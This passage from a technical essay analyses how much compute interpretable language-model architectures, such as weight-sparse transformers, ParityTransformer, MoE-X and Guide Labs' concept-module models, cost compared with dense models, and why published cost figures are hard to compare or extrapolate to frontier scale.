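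| Sparse exponent divided by dense exponent | Change in multiplier over 1,000 times the compute | Over 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Falls 1.4-fold | Falls 2-fold |
| 1.00 | None | None |
| 0.95 | Rises 1.4-fold | Rises 2-fold |
| 0.90 | Rises 2-fold | Rises 4-fold |
| 0.80 | Rises 4-fold | Rises 16-fold |

If the dense exponent is 0.15, a sparse-to-dense ratio of 0.95 gives a sparse exponent of 0.1425. Loss curves with exponents this close would look parallel on most plots, so only very precise measurements could rule out a doubling of the capability cost.

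The cost is worse if the sparse model's loss has a higher floor than the dense model's. More compute would never take the sparse model below that floor, but a dense model could reach it with a finite amount. The multiplier would then grow without limit, eventually in proportion to the sparse model's compute.

The effect starts well before the floor. Suppose a sparse model's loss is always 0.05 nats above that of the best dense model trained with the same compute. On the Chinchilla fit, the multiplier would rise like this:

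| Training compute, in operations | Dense reducible loss | Multiplier for a gap of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 nats | 1.4 |
| 9 × 10²² | 0.3 nats | 2.7 |
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 0.1 nats | 14 |

A constant gap in nats therefore means that sparse models need a growing multiple of the compute dense models use to reach the same loss. The same is true of a constant percentage gap in total loss, which appears as two parallel lines when both axes are logarithmic. If the sparse loss is always 2% higher than the dense loss, it stays at least 2% above the floor at any model size.

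### What superposition implies about scale

Superposition gives a reason to expect the cost to grow. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit derive bounds suggesting that a layer of width $d$ can compute up to about $d^2$ features if they share neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mack and colleagues cite this result alongside a theoretical model by Hänni and colleagues, in which superposition helps a network compute features as well as store them. Giving every feature its own neuron would require up to about $d^2$ neurons, which is 1,000 times the original width when $d$ is 1,000 and 10,000 times when $d$ is 10,000.

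But a neuron with few connections needs little computation. Suppose each feature is present only when two particular features in the previous layer are both present. A neuron that computes only that feature then needs two nonzero weights. The table compares two ways to compute a million such features, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Design of the layer | Neurons | Nonzero weights | Weights including zeros |
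|---|---|---|---|
| Features share neurons | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 million |
| One neuron per feature | 1 million | 2 million | Up to 1 trillion |

The largest figure assumes that the previous layer also has a million separate neurons. If we make the shared layer ten times as wide, the separated version still needs only twice as many nonzero weights, but the ratio of total weights rises from a million to 100 million. The compute multiplier could therefore stay near 2 if we count only useful operations, but it could grow in proportion to the dense model's size if the hardware also multiplies by every zero. Compute-optimal model size grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a millionfold increase in compute would raise the multiplier that includes zeros about 1,000-fold.

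This is close to a worst case because it assumes that dense models use all their theoretical capacity and that interpretability requires complete separation. But real features may depend on many more than two others, and training may not find the sparse solution.

The example also shows why a constant multiplier at fixed sparsity, as in the law Frantar and colleagues fitted, isn't enough. As the layer in the example grows, the fraction of nonzero weights has to fall from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50 million. In a sparse model that kept the same fraction, more features would have to share neurons.

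Existing weight-sparse models are far from fully separating concepts. Gao and colleagues report that many concepts are spread across several nodes that also serve other functions, especially in circuits for more complex tasks. They suggest that widths in the millions instead of the thousands might solve this. They also suggest that a small amount of superposition among a few nodes might be fundamentally advantageous, in which case removing the last of it could reduce capability by a particularly large amount.

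*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* gives another reason why the exponents might differ. In its toy models with strong superposition, loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/d$, where $d$ is the model's width, for many different distributions of feature frequency. Without superposition, a model with $n$ neurons represents only the $n$ most common features, and its loss depends on how common the rest are. If the frequency of the $i$th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-a}$, the loss from the missing features is proportional to $n^{1-a}$. For $a = 2$, both losses fall at the same rate. For $a = 1.5$, the model without superposition needs a width proportional to $d^2$ to match a model with superposition of width $d$. Language has a long tail of rare features, which suggests the less favourable case, but these toy models only store and recover features and don't have to predict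 text.

Other overheads become relatively smaller with scale. If an interpretable component's computation grows in proportion to the model's width, its share of the total falls as the model grows, because computation in the dense layers grows with the square of the width. The Guide Labs design has this kind of overhead.

### The Guide Labs experiment

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a concept module to two kinds of language model. One predicts the next token, and the other is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can generate several at once. Two of the researchers co-founded Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in finding a low capability cost.

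The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the final prediction. It splits the model's last internal vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 concepts with human-readable labels, and $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains. The model's final step is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three terms. To train the labelled concepts, the researchers used an automatic system to mark which ones appear in each chunk of training text.

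They measured the cost with IsoFLOP curves, which compare models of different sizes trained with the same compute. For each compute budget, they trained four to six sizes, fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best achievable loss. This avoids the badly proportioned baselines that complicate the ParityTransformer estimates. They also gave each checkpoint its own learning-rate decay, so that an unfinished schedule didn't put any model at a disadvantage.

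Madsen and colleagues' compute budgets cover a factor of about 50, although they describe their results as covering three orders of magnitude. The four budgets for dense models run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, and those for concept models from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$, so the two ranges overlap over only a factor of 10. The one run far outside these ranges is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model with a concept module. It used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations and has no dense counterpart.

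### A shift in the exponent is not a fixed cost

A fixed shift in a scaling exponent changes the multiplier more and more as compute increases. The cost of interpretability can therefore grow with scale even if, as Madsen and colleagues conclude, the concept module shifts the exponents by only a "small, fixed" offset. They take that offset to mean that the cost doesn't grow. Their main exponents come from power laws without a floor, so we can put them directly into the formula for $m(C)$.

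| Model | Dense exponent | Exponent with concepts | Implied change in multiplier over 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.070 | Falls 3.2-fold |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | Falls 12-fold |

The shift favours the interpretable models, and in both rows it is larger than the published 90% confidence intervals can explain. Its size is still very uncertain. For next-token models, combining the extremes of the intervals gives a fall of between 1.7-fold and 5.3-fold.

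These results also conflict with the company's earlier account. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained three sizes of each kind of model, described the loss lines with and without concepts as "essentially parallel", and called the cost a fixed tax. Equal exponents would support that description if the loss floor were zero, but the exponents in the later results are clearly unequal.

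The interpretable models are unlikely ever to need less compute than dense ones, although they eventually would if the new exponents continued to hold. The researchers don't claim this will happen, and they attribute the steeper slope to using the same concept library in models of every size. The library takes up a much larger share of a small model, which raises its loss and makes the later improvement look faster. The concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, compared with about 4% of Steerling-8B's.

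We can calculate the extra work per token from the study's formula for training compute.

| Dense backbone | Compute per token with concepts, relative to the backbone alone |
|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2.9 |
| 87 million | 1.5 |
| 198 million | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.1 |
| Steerling-8B | About 1.03 |

This part of the cost does shrink as models get larger, and it would be negligible for a much larger model with the same library. A richer library would raise it again, and a more capable model might need one if it uses more concepts.

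The extra arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole difference in exponents. If the best model size rises from about 200 million parameters at the smallest concept budget to 1.5 billion at the largest, the arithmetic overhead would reduce the multiplier by a factor of about 1.2. Over the same range, the fitted exponents imply a 1.8-fold fall for next-token models and a 3.4-fold fall for diffusion models. Small models may also lose more because their narrow internal vectors have to serve the concept objectives as well as the predictions. That extra loss would also shrink as models grow, but the study doesn't test it separately.

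The fitted floors don't help show whether the cost grows or shrinks, probably because the data are too limited to locate them. With the concept module, the estimated floor falls from 1.86 to 1.19 nats for next-token models and from 2.66 to 1.94 for diffusion models. If these estimates were right, interpretable models would end up about 0.7 nats better than any dense model could be. But the three parts of $h$ add up to $h$ itself, so a concept model can't make any prediction that its backbone couldn't make alone. For next-token models, the confidence intervals run from 1.52 to 1.93 without concepts and from 0.49 to 1.59 with them.

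The fitted floor also depends on how the loss is estimated. Estimating a diffusion model's loss requires masking text at random, and Madsen and colleagues tried four ways of doing this on the same dense diffusion models. The fitted floor ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 nats. They used one method throughout the main comparison, so it is fair within each pair, but no single floor is reliable enough to establish how the cost changes at large scale.

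### How informative is the 8-billion-parameter run?

Madsen and colleagues also used their small diffusion models with concepts to predict the loss of Steerling-8B. A curve with a floor predicted 2.61 nats, and the measured loss was 2.72. They present the 0.11-nat difference as evidence that interpretable models scale predictably.

This is a reasonable forecast for a run with about 250 times the compute of the largest budget in the sweep. But 0.11 nats is the error in predicting an interpretable model's loss from other interpretable models. The study doesn't compare interpretable and dense models at this size, so the multiplier would be unknown even if the forecast were perfect.

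The forecasting error is also large compared with the cost it might obscure. An error of 0.11 nats corresponds to about 2.8 times the compute with the fitted floor of 1.94 nats and an exponent of 0.15, or about 1.8 times with no floor and the fitted exponent of 0.072. So the cost of the concept module could have roughly doubled between the small models and Steerling-8B without being distinguishable from the forecasting error.

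The same run shows that we shouldn't extrapolate the exponents in the earlier table. A power law without a floor predicted a loss of about 2.25 nats for Steerling-8B, which was 0.47 nats too low. That error implies an average exponent of about 0.04 between the top of the sweep and Steerling-8B, compared with 0.072 within the sweep. The loss curves of dense models presumably flatten too, but we can't tell which kind flattens more without a dense diffusion model of similar size.

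Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This makes an enormous capability loss less likely, but the other models also differ in their data and training methods, so these benchmarks don't isolate the effect of interpretability. A dense diffusion model trained on the same 1.35 trillion tokens would give a much cleaner comparison, but it would be expensive, since pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU hours.

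Two problems appeared in the large run that smaller experiments had missed. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the middle of pretraining and then fell by about a quarter. The researchers attributed the drop to a schedule that masked more and more of the text, which had looked slightly better than the alternative in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the final third of pretraining, the labelled and discovered concepts also began to carry overlapping information. The team changed the method for a further 150 billion tokens of training to address these and other weaknesses. Neither problem proves that interpretability reduces capability more in larger models.

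### Most of the network stays dense

The concept module comes after a dense transformer, so the attention and feed-forward layers can use superposition as freely as in any other model. Researchers can see which concepts contributed to the final scores but can't use the module to trace how the earlier layers computed those concepts. The study therefore measures how much capability a model loses when only its last step is made interpretable. We expect this loss to be much smaller than the loss from making a whole network sparse.

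Even at this last step, the small capability loss depends on keeping the residual. When Madsen and colleagues removed it from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, validation loss was higher throughout training, and HellaSwag accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the residual. They kept it in Steerling-8B, partly because they didn't know how the penalty would grow with scale. Like the LayerNorm in SoLU models, the residual lets the model get around the restriction.

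The scaling results for next-token and diffusion models all come from the version with the residual, so we have no measurement of how the loss in capability changes with scale when every prediction has to pass through concepts. The 2025 post by Ismail and colleagues describes a module without a residual and reports benchmark curves that almost overlap with those of dense models. This is hard to reconcile with the later experiment, but the two modules differ in other ways, so the results may not directly contradict each other.

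Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale. Four measures improve with compute in both kinds of model: how accurately the model detects labelled concepts, how independent the labelled and discovered parts are, how much of each prediction comes from concepts instead of the residual, and how well the words a concept promotes match its label. In Steerling-8B, about 88% of the total size of the contributions to predictions comes from concepts, including discovered ones that have no human label.

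It isn't surprising that most of these measures improve, because training directly rewards accurate detection and independence, and also rewards a small residual. The match between words and labels is more interesting because no training objective directly connects the two. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) acknowledges that the measures test the interface the architecture was trained to provide. None of them shows whether the dense layers underneath become easier or harder to understand.

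The forecast for independence is also less encouraging than Guide Labs suggests. The company says that Steerling-8B did better than predicted, which is true for a fit based only on total compute. That fit predicted a score of 2.16, and the model scored 1.55, where lower is better. But a fit that treats parameters and tokens separately predicted 0.62, much better than the model's actual score. This second fit also explained the small models' results better, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 compared with 0.75.

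### Other apparent trends

The ParityTransformer's token ratio falls from 9.4 at 205 million parameters to 6.7 at 1.3 billion. Two points aren't enough to show that this decline would continue, especially when the comparisons behind them are so different. If it did continue as a power law, the ratio would be about 0.9 for a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, and the interpretable model would need fewer tokens than the dense one.

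| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer's training tokens per parameter | 98 | 15 |
| Dense model's training tokens per parameter | 10 | 2.3 |
| Dense learning-rate schedule | Unfinished | Finished |

The direction of the trend depends on corrections that nobody has measured. Correcting only for the sizes of the dense models gives a ratio of about 10 in both cases, which removes the trend. Adding the earlier guess about the unfinished schedule raises the smaller model's ratio to more than 20, which makes the trend steeper than it was before either correction.

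The extra time per token is better evidence that the cost shrinks, since Mack and colleagues measured it directly on the same hardware. In both the two-level and three-level designs, it is about half as large at 1.3 billion parameters as at 205 million. This fits the general pattern for added computation that grows more slowly than the computation in the dense layers. However, the trained version uses only 32,768 of the $d^2$ feature directions the method can generate at width $d$, which is about 4.2 million in the larger model. If larger models need to use more of these directions to remain interpretable, the overhead may stop falling.

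Two other designs show no clear trend. Monet's estimated multipliers are nearly the same at 1.4 and 4.1 billion parameters. SoLU models with LayerNorm performed like ordinary models of about the same size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, a much wider range than any other comparison here covers. This is fairly good evidence that SoLU's capability cost stays constant as models grow, but because of the LayerNorm, it is weak evidence about designs that restrict the model more strictly.

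In the frontier plot, widening weight-sparse models at fixed L0 improves both loss and circuit size, but the multiplier depends on whether these models improve as quickly as dense models do.

In an invented example, quadrupling a sparse model's total parameters lowers its reducible loss from 1.20 to 1.15 nats. If the hardware multiplies by every zero, training the wider model on the same number of tokens takes four times as much compute. A dense model whose reducible loss scales with compute at an exponent of 0.15 needs only 1.33 times as much compute for the same improvement. The sparse model's compute multiplier therefore triples, even though the model has become more capable and perhaps more interpretable.

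## Which reported costs can be compared with one another?

Reported costs for interpretable architectures run from roughly nothing to a thousandfold, but few of the numbers measure the same thing. We can compare two of them directly only if five conditions hold:

1. Both studies hold the same quantity equal, such as loss or training tokens.
2. Both count compute the same way (nominal operations, executed operations or time) and for the same stage (training or inference).
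3. Both tune the dense reference as carefully as the sparse model, and train it near the best size and length for its loss.
4. Both use similar text and models of similar scale.
5. Both measure interpretability in the same way, and their models reach a similar level of it.

Expressing the cost as a compute multiplier relaxes the fourth condition a little. The weight-sparse transformers have a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and the ParityTransformer has one of 50,304, so a nat per token means something different for each. A multiplier compares each model with a dense model that has the same vocabulary, so the unit cancels. But the multiplier still depends on how good the dense model is and probably on how many rare features the text contains.

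The third condition is harder to check because tuning practices vary. Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates in every experiment. Mack and colleagues gave their sparse and dense models different peak learning rates and used earlier sweeps to choose the length of their main dense run. Korznikov and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for all 35 models, which could suit some widths better than others.

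### The reported costs side by side

| Model | Kind of sparsity | Largest scale | Baseline | What was matched | Unit of cost | Reported cost | Interpretability measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Weights, with mild activation sparsity | 14.8 million nonzero weights, about 1 billion in total (frontier plot) | Dense models, not specified | "Comparable capability" | Training and inference compute, count not specified | 100–1,000 times | Edges per circuit on 20 Python tasks |
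| Sparse Transformer | Activations | 22 million parameters outside the vocabulary (main model) | Narrower dense model | Loss and training tokens | Neurons per layer | 8 times | Descriptions of neurons, neurons per circuit |
| ParityTransformer | Inputs to feed-forward layers | 1.3 billion parameters | Dense model of the same size | Loss, within about 1% | Training cost | 8–14 times | Feature tests, edits, steering |
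| Monet | Experts | 4.1 billion parameters | Dense model, 3.8 billion | Training tokens, roughly total parameters | Benchmark average | 0.9–1.7 points at the largest size | Examples of experts, removal tests |
| MoE-X | Experts and activations | Medium-sized language model (the small one has 180 million active parameters) | Dense model and ordinary mixture | Active parameters (chess), model size (ordinary mixture) | Loss | None on chess; from 0.04 nats better to 0.06 worse than the ordinary mixture on web text | Recovery of the chessboard from neurons |
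| Guide Labs | Concepts after a dense network | 8 billion parameters | Dense models in small runs, other open models at 8 billion | Training compute in small runs only | Scaling exponent, benchmark average | "Small, fixed" offset; within about 10% of open models | Concept detection and share of predictions |

Only the weight-sparse transformer and the ParityTransformer have a reported compute multiplier. No two rows use the same interpretability protocol, so every pair fails the fifth condition.

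### 100–1,000 times against 8–14 times

Mack and colleagues place these two figures side by side and call their model a "practical middle ground" between weight-sparse models and dense models explained after training. Dividing one range by the other suggests that a ParityTransformer takes 7 to 125 times less compute to train than a weight-sparse transformer.

Both figures are meant to compare equally capable models, so the first condition roughly holds, but the other four don't. Mack and colleagues multiplied a token ratio by measured training time, while Gao and colleagues don't say which operations they counted. The ParityTransformer's dense baselines are flawed, and the weight-sparse transformer's are unknown. One project trained on Python and the other on educational web text, at very different scales. The ParityTransformer restricts only what enters its feed-forward layers, while weight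 sparsity applies to almost the whole network.

The ranges also cover different stages. The weight-sparse range includes inference, but the range of 8 to 14 applies only to training, because most of it comes from extra training tokens. If inference slows down by the same factor as training, the multiples for inference are well below that range. The large two-level ParityTransformer would take about 1.2 times as long per token as a dense model of the same size, and about 5 times as long as the 330-million-parameter dense model that could probably match its loss.

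A bigger problem is that sparsity is adjustable. Under the law that Wu and colleagues fitted, a weight-sparse model with 1 weight in 16 nonzero needs about 7 times the executed compute of a dense model, slightly less than the ParityTransformer's 8 times. The difference between 8 and 100 could therefore come largely from how sparse the models are rather than from where the sparsity is applied. We don't know whether a model with 1 weight in 16 nonzero would be as readable as a ParityTransformer, so we can't yet tell which architecture needs less compute for the same readability.

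The ratio between the two figures has no clear meaning, but their order may still be right for training these particular models. Even the most pessimistic correction to the ParityTransformer's baselines gave a figure of about 31 times, and the model's dense matrices suit GPUs much better.

### Eight times the neurons against a compute multiplier

The Sparse Transformer has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Since every model trained on the same number of tokens, converting this into a compute multiplier is simple in principle. For a dense model of any width,

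$$m = \frac{r}{f}$$

where $r$ is the sparse model's compute per token divided by the dense model's, and $f$ is the fraction of its training run that the dense model needs to reach the sparse model's loss of 1.466. The relevant dense model is the one that gives the largest $m$, because it reaches that loss with the least compute.

If we count only the layers and assume the hardware skips no operations, the published pair has $r = 5.7$ and $f = 1$, so the multiplier $r/f$ is 5.7. A dense model twice as wide has $r = 3.4$. Its multiplier would be 6.8 if it reached 1.466 halfway through training, and 34 if it did so after a tenth of the run. A dense model as wide as the sparse one has $r = 1$, so its multiplier would be 10 if it reached 1.466 after a tenth of the run.

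Finding $f$ requires the loss of each wider dense model throughout training, which one could estimate from the checkpoints released by Korznikov and colleagues.

The value of $r$ is also uncertain. It falls from 5.7 to about 1.2 if training skips every inactive neuron perfectly. It also falls if we include the final step of scoring the vocabulary, which takes the same work in both models. Including this step lowers $r$ from 5.7 to 3.8 with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and to 2.1 with 50,000. The effect is large because the models are small. A useful conversion therefore needs the vocabulary size and measured training times as well as the loss curves.

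"Eight times the neurons" could mean a multiplier well below or well above 8, so it can't be ranked against the ParityTransformer's 8.

### Within 10% of models trained on more compute

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has a benchmark average within about 10% of those of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison does not bound the capability cost of interpretability.

Converting a gap in scores into a gap in compute requires knowing how quickly scores rise with compute. Suppose, generously, that we know this and that closing a 10% gap takes 10 times the compute. If a comparison model used $k$ times Steerling-8B's compute, a model on the same curve could match Steerling-8B's score with $k/10$ times Steerling-8B's compute. Steerling-8B therefore needs $10/k$ times as much compute for the same score. That is 5 times as much if $k = 2$, but only about 0.6 times as much if $k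 = 16$, which would make Steerling-8B the more efficient model. We can't tell which figure is closer to the truth from an average over models with such different budgets.

A percentage drop is also ambiguous. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 60% to 54% is a 10% drop in the score but a 17% drop in the margin above guessing.

Even an exact multiplier would reflect the whole training recipe, so better training text could easily hide a real capability cost of the concept module. The company's smaller runs did include matching dense models, so they are much better evidence about that cost despite their scale.

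### Why the cheapest design isn't necessarily the best

A lower capability cost is an advantage only if the model is at least as interpretable as the alternative. Ranking architectures by cost alone would put an ordinary dense model first, with a multiplier of 1. One architecture dominates another if it does no worse on compute, capability and interpretability, and better on at least one. If one design has a multiplier of 10 and circuits of 500 edges, and another has a multiplier of 200 and circuits of 50 edges, neither dominates. Dividing interpretability by cost wouldn't show which is better, because ease of understanding isn't proportional to edge count.

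Dominance also requires measuring both models on the same axes, and measures that look the same often aren't. The circuits that Korznikov and colleagues found have a median of 12 neurons, and the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found has 12 nodes, but these counts can't show which model is simpler because they were made differently. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' circuits explains a single prompt, and their method leaves attention out of the count and sets discarded neurons to zero. Gao and colleagues' circuit works for every prompt in its task, and their method counts attention channels and residual connections as nodes and fixes discarded nodes at their averages.

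Results for automated descriptions are also hard to compare because the baselines differ. Sparse training looks very helpful for the Sparse Transformer, which is compared with raw dense neurons, but slightly harmful for the ParityTransformer, which scores 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for features from two kinds of autoencoder.

Comparisons also depend on the extraction tool. Korznikov and colleagues used their sparse model, whose neurons are known, to test an autoencoder against a transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its output. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest direction found was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. A sparse architecture that beats a dense model analyzed with an autoencoder might not beat the same model analyzed with a transcoder.

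Reported costs sometimes use different definitions of interpretability. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argue that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design, and report interpretable language models that match opaque ones. They require a model to use concepts the way its user does, to let only those concepts determine its output, and to combine them in ways the user can follow. Steerling-8B breaks the second requirement, because its residual can change a prediction while the concepts stay fixed. As stated, the requirements don't limit how the model computes its concepts, which is what weight sparsity is meant to reveal. A cost of zero under this definition therefore doesn't contradict a cost of several hundred under the one used for weight sparsity.

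### Head-to-head studies

Barbiero and colleagues describe a persistent gap between theories of interpretability and the design of interpretable methods, which they say has led to inconsistent evaluation protocols and methods that are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. This would help in comparing interpretability, but the framework would still need to be paired with models trained for comparison.

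The chess experiment by Yang and colleagues is the closest existing example. It gives the same tests to six designs with the same number of active parameters. The ordinary mixture does at least as well as the dense model, PEER and the vertical Monet on loss, coverage and reconstruction, so it dominates all three on these measures. MoE-X dominates the ordinary mixture, and fails to dominate the horizontal Monet only because that model's loss is 0.001 nats lower. These results are much clearer than any comparison in the table above, but they cover only chess and leave out training compute, and MoE-X had the advantage of starting from a trained dense model.

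Herbst and colleagues ran the same concept tests on 12 language models. The mixture-of-experts models had cleaner individual neurons and varied less from concept to concept, while the dense models did not represent some concepts well. The tests measure interpretability the same way for every model, but the models came from different developers and were trained on different text, so the results can't be used to calculate a capability cost. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's comparison of individual weights can't be used for this either, because it doesn't report losses for the dense models.

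None of the six projects in the table trains weight-sparse, activation-sparse and expert-sparse language models under one protocol.

### The smallest experiment that would fill the gap

A small team could run a direct cost comparison. It would need one text dataset, one vocabulary and four architectures: a dense transformer, a weight-sparse transformer, a Sparse Transformer and a mixture of experts like MoE-X.

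The dense reference curve could come from four model sizes at each of three compute budgets, with every run finishing its learning-rate schedule. Each sparse design would have three levels of sparsity at each of two budgets, to give a frontier instead of a point. For the mixture, one level should be an ordinary mixture with no changes for interpretability. Training each of these 30 configurations at three learning rates would take 90 runs. Two more random seeds for one configuration of each design, including the dense one, would add eight runs and show the size of the noise.

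Mack and colleagues trained their smaller ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens in about 32 GPU hours, at roughly $4 per GPU hour. By that standard, a model with 500 million total parameters would take about 8 GPU hours to train on 2 billion tokens. All 98 runs would cost about $3,000 even if each model were that large, though weight-sparse training would probably be slower than this assumes.

The team should record nominal operations, executed operations and GPU time for every run, then compare interpretability at matched loss using at least three tests:

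- The size of circuits, with the same search and the same treatment of discarded nodes for every model. Drori's nonsense task should be included as a check on whether the search invents circuits.
- Automated descriptions of neurons, with autoencoder and transcoder features from the dense model as additional baselines.
- A practical task with a known answer.

Mack and colleagues have already tried a suitable task. They planted an association between two words in 1,024 places in the training text, fine-tuned the model on that text, and used the model's features to search for 100 affected documents among 12,800 clean ones. The test works with any architecture, since it needs only a list of numbers for each document. ParityTransformer features did about as well as autoencoder features, but precision was low for every method, so an easier version of the test may be needed to distinguish good designs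 from bad ones.

The circuit searches could easily take more compute than training. Gao and colleagues' procedure uses 5,120 searches per model, which is too many for models this small. Five tasks with 32 searches each would be a reasonable compromise.

If one design had the lowest multiplier at every level of interpretability on all three tests, it would dominate the others at this scale. If the order changed from test to test, a developer would have to choose a design based on what they wanted to understand.

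## What can be said about frontier-scale models?

Most studies that compare interpretable models with matching dense ones used at least 200,000 times less compute than a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The evidence is enough to conclude that pretraining a weight-sparse frontier model is impractical today, but not to reliably estimate the capability cost of any interpretable design at that scale.

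### How far away the frontier is

At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, the largest ParityTransformer took about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations to train and Steerling-8B took about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$. (Guide Labs' own count for Steerling-8B is $7.6 \times 10^{22}$.) Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the largest known training run at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, for xAI's Grok 4. It also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models have probably used more and the distances below are probably too small.

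| Model | Training operations, including zeros | Grok 4's compute relative to this | Dense counterpart in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer, main model | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 800 million times | Yes |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3 billion parameters | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 3 million times | Yes |
| Weight-sparse transformer, 1 billion total parameters | 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 million times | Yes, but not specified |
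| Monet, 4.1 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 200,000 times | Yes |
| Steerling-8B | 6.5 × 10²² | 8,000 times | No |

Steerling-8B is by far the closest to frontier scale, but it has no dense counterpart. The Guide Labs experiments that include dense models stop at $10^{20}$ training operations, and Grok 4 used 5 million times as many.

The gap is even larger when measured by capability. If a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense one, the model in the table is only as capable as a dense model trained with about $2 \times 10^{17}$ to $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Training Grok 4 took at least 240 million times as many operations as training that dense model.

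When extrapolating this far, even a trend too weak to notice can change the answer. If the ParityTransformer's multiplier rose by 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, it would nearly double by the time compute reached Grok 4's level.

### How other gains changed with scale

Researchers have more experience with changes that make training more efficient, and these gains are as hard to extrapolate as cost multipliers. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with scale.

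In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured one such change in detail. They trained transformers and LSTMs with up to 29 million parameters. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. We can treat the LSTM as the less efficient design and see how many times more compute it needs than the transformer at several scales.

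| Where the comparison is made | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 nats (about 10¹⁵ operations for the transformer) | 7.9 times |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 nats | 29 times |
| Typical compute in 2017 | 77 times |
| Typical compute in 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations) | 352 times |

Someone who measured the LSTM's multiplier at the smallest scale and assumed it was constant would have been wrong by a factor of more than 40 at the largest. The multiplier at the largest scale is a long extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to the LSTM's scaling exponent. They also found very little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning could narrow the gap.

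The exponent hardly changed, however, when the same researchers replaced a modern transformer's activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule with older versions. This suggests that replacing a whole architecture is more likely to change how loss scales than replacing a few components, though the evidence for a general rule is thin because it covers only one architectural transition. A weight-sparse transformer seems closer to a new architecture because it restricts almost every connection, while a concept module added after a dense network is closer to a component.

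Researchers also disagree about how common such changes are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted historical results and judged that improvements in scaling exponents had contributed negligibly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the newer finding that progress has favoured large scales, but suggests a different explanation, that developers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they were scaling up compute. If so, how much capability an interpretable architecture loses at the frontier depends partly on whether anyone tries to design one for that scale. Researchers who choose among designs using billion-parameter models may discard those that would work best in larger ones.

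### When the trend comes from tuning

Studies of optimizers show that tuning can easily create or hide a trend. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The standard choice is AdamW, and many papers have claimed that newer optimizers train models up to twice as fast.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternative optimizers separately at several model sizes. They calculated how many tokens AdamW needed to match each alternative's final loss, much as Mack and colleagues calculated the ParityTransformer's token ratio. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Many earlier claims of speedups reflected a weak baseline, since tuning the learning rate alone made one widely copied AdamW recipe up to twice as fast.

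The remaining advantage also shrank, from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

But Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This required adjusting the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that pulls weights towards zero) to the model's width. With incorrect adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. The two studies differ too much to settle which trend is right, but together they show that an apparent effect of model size may instead come from how well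 researchers tuned the larger models.

The same could happen to an interpretable architecture. If its settings suit small models and a team reuses them in large ones, it will seem to fall further behind dense models as scale increases. It will seem to catch up if the dense baselines are tuned better at small scale than at large scale. Qiu and colleagues note that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute, so even slight mistuning could distort the comparison. Sparse models also have settings that dense ones lack. Gao and colleagues found that the learning rate should rise as L0 falls, for example, but they established this on small models.

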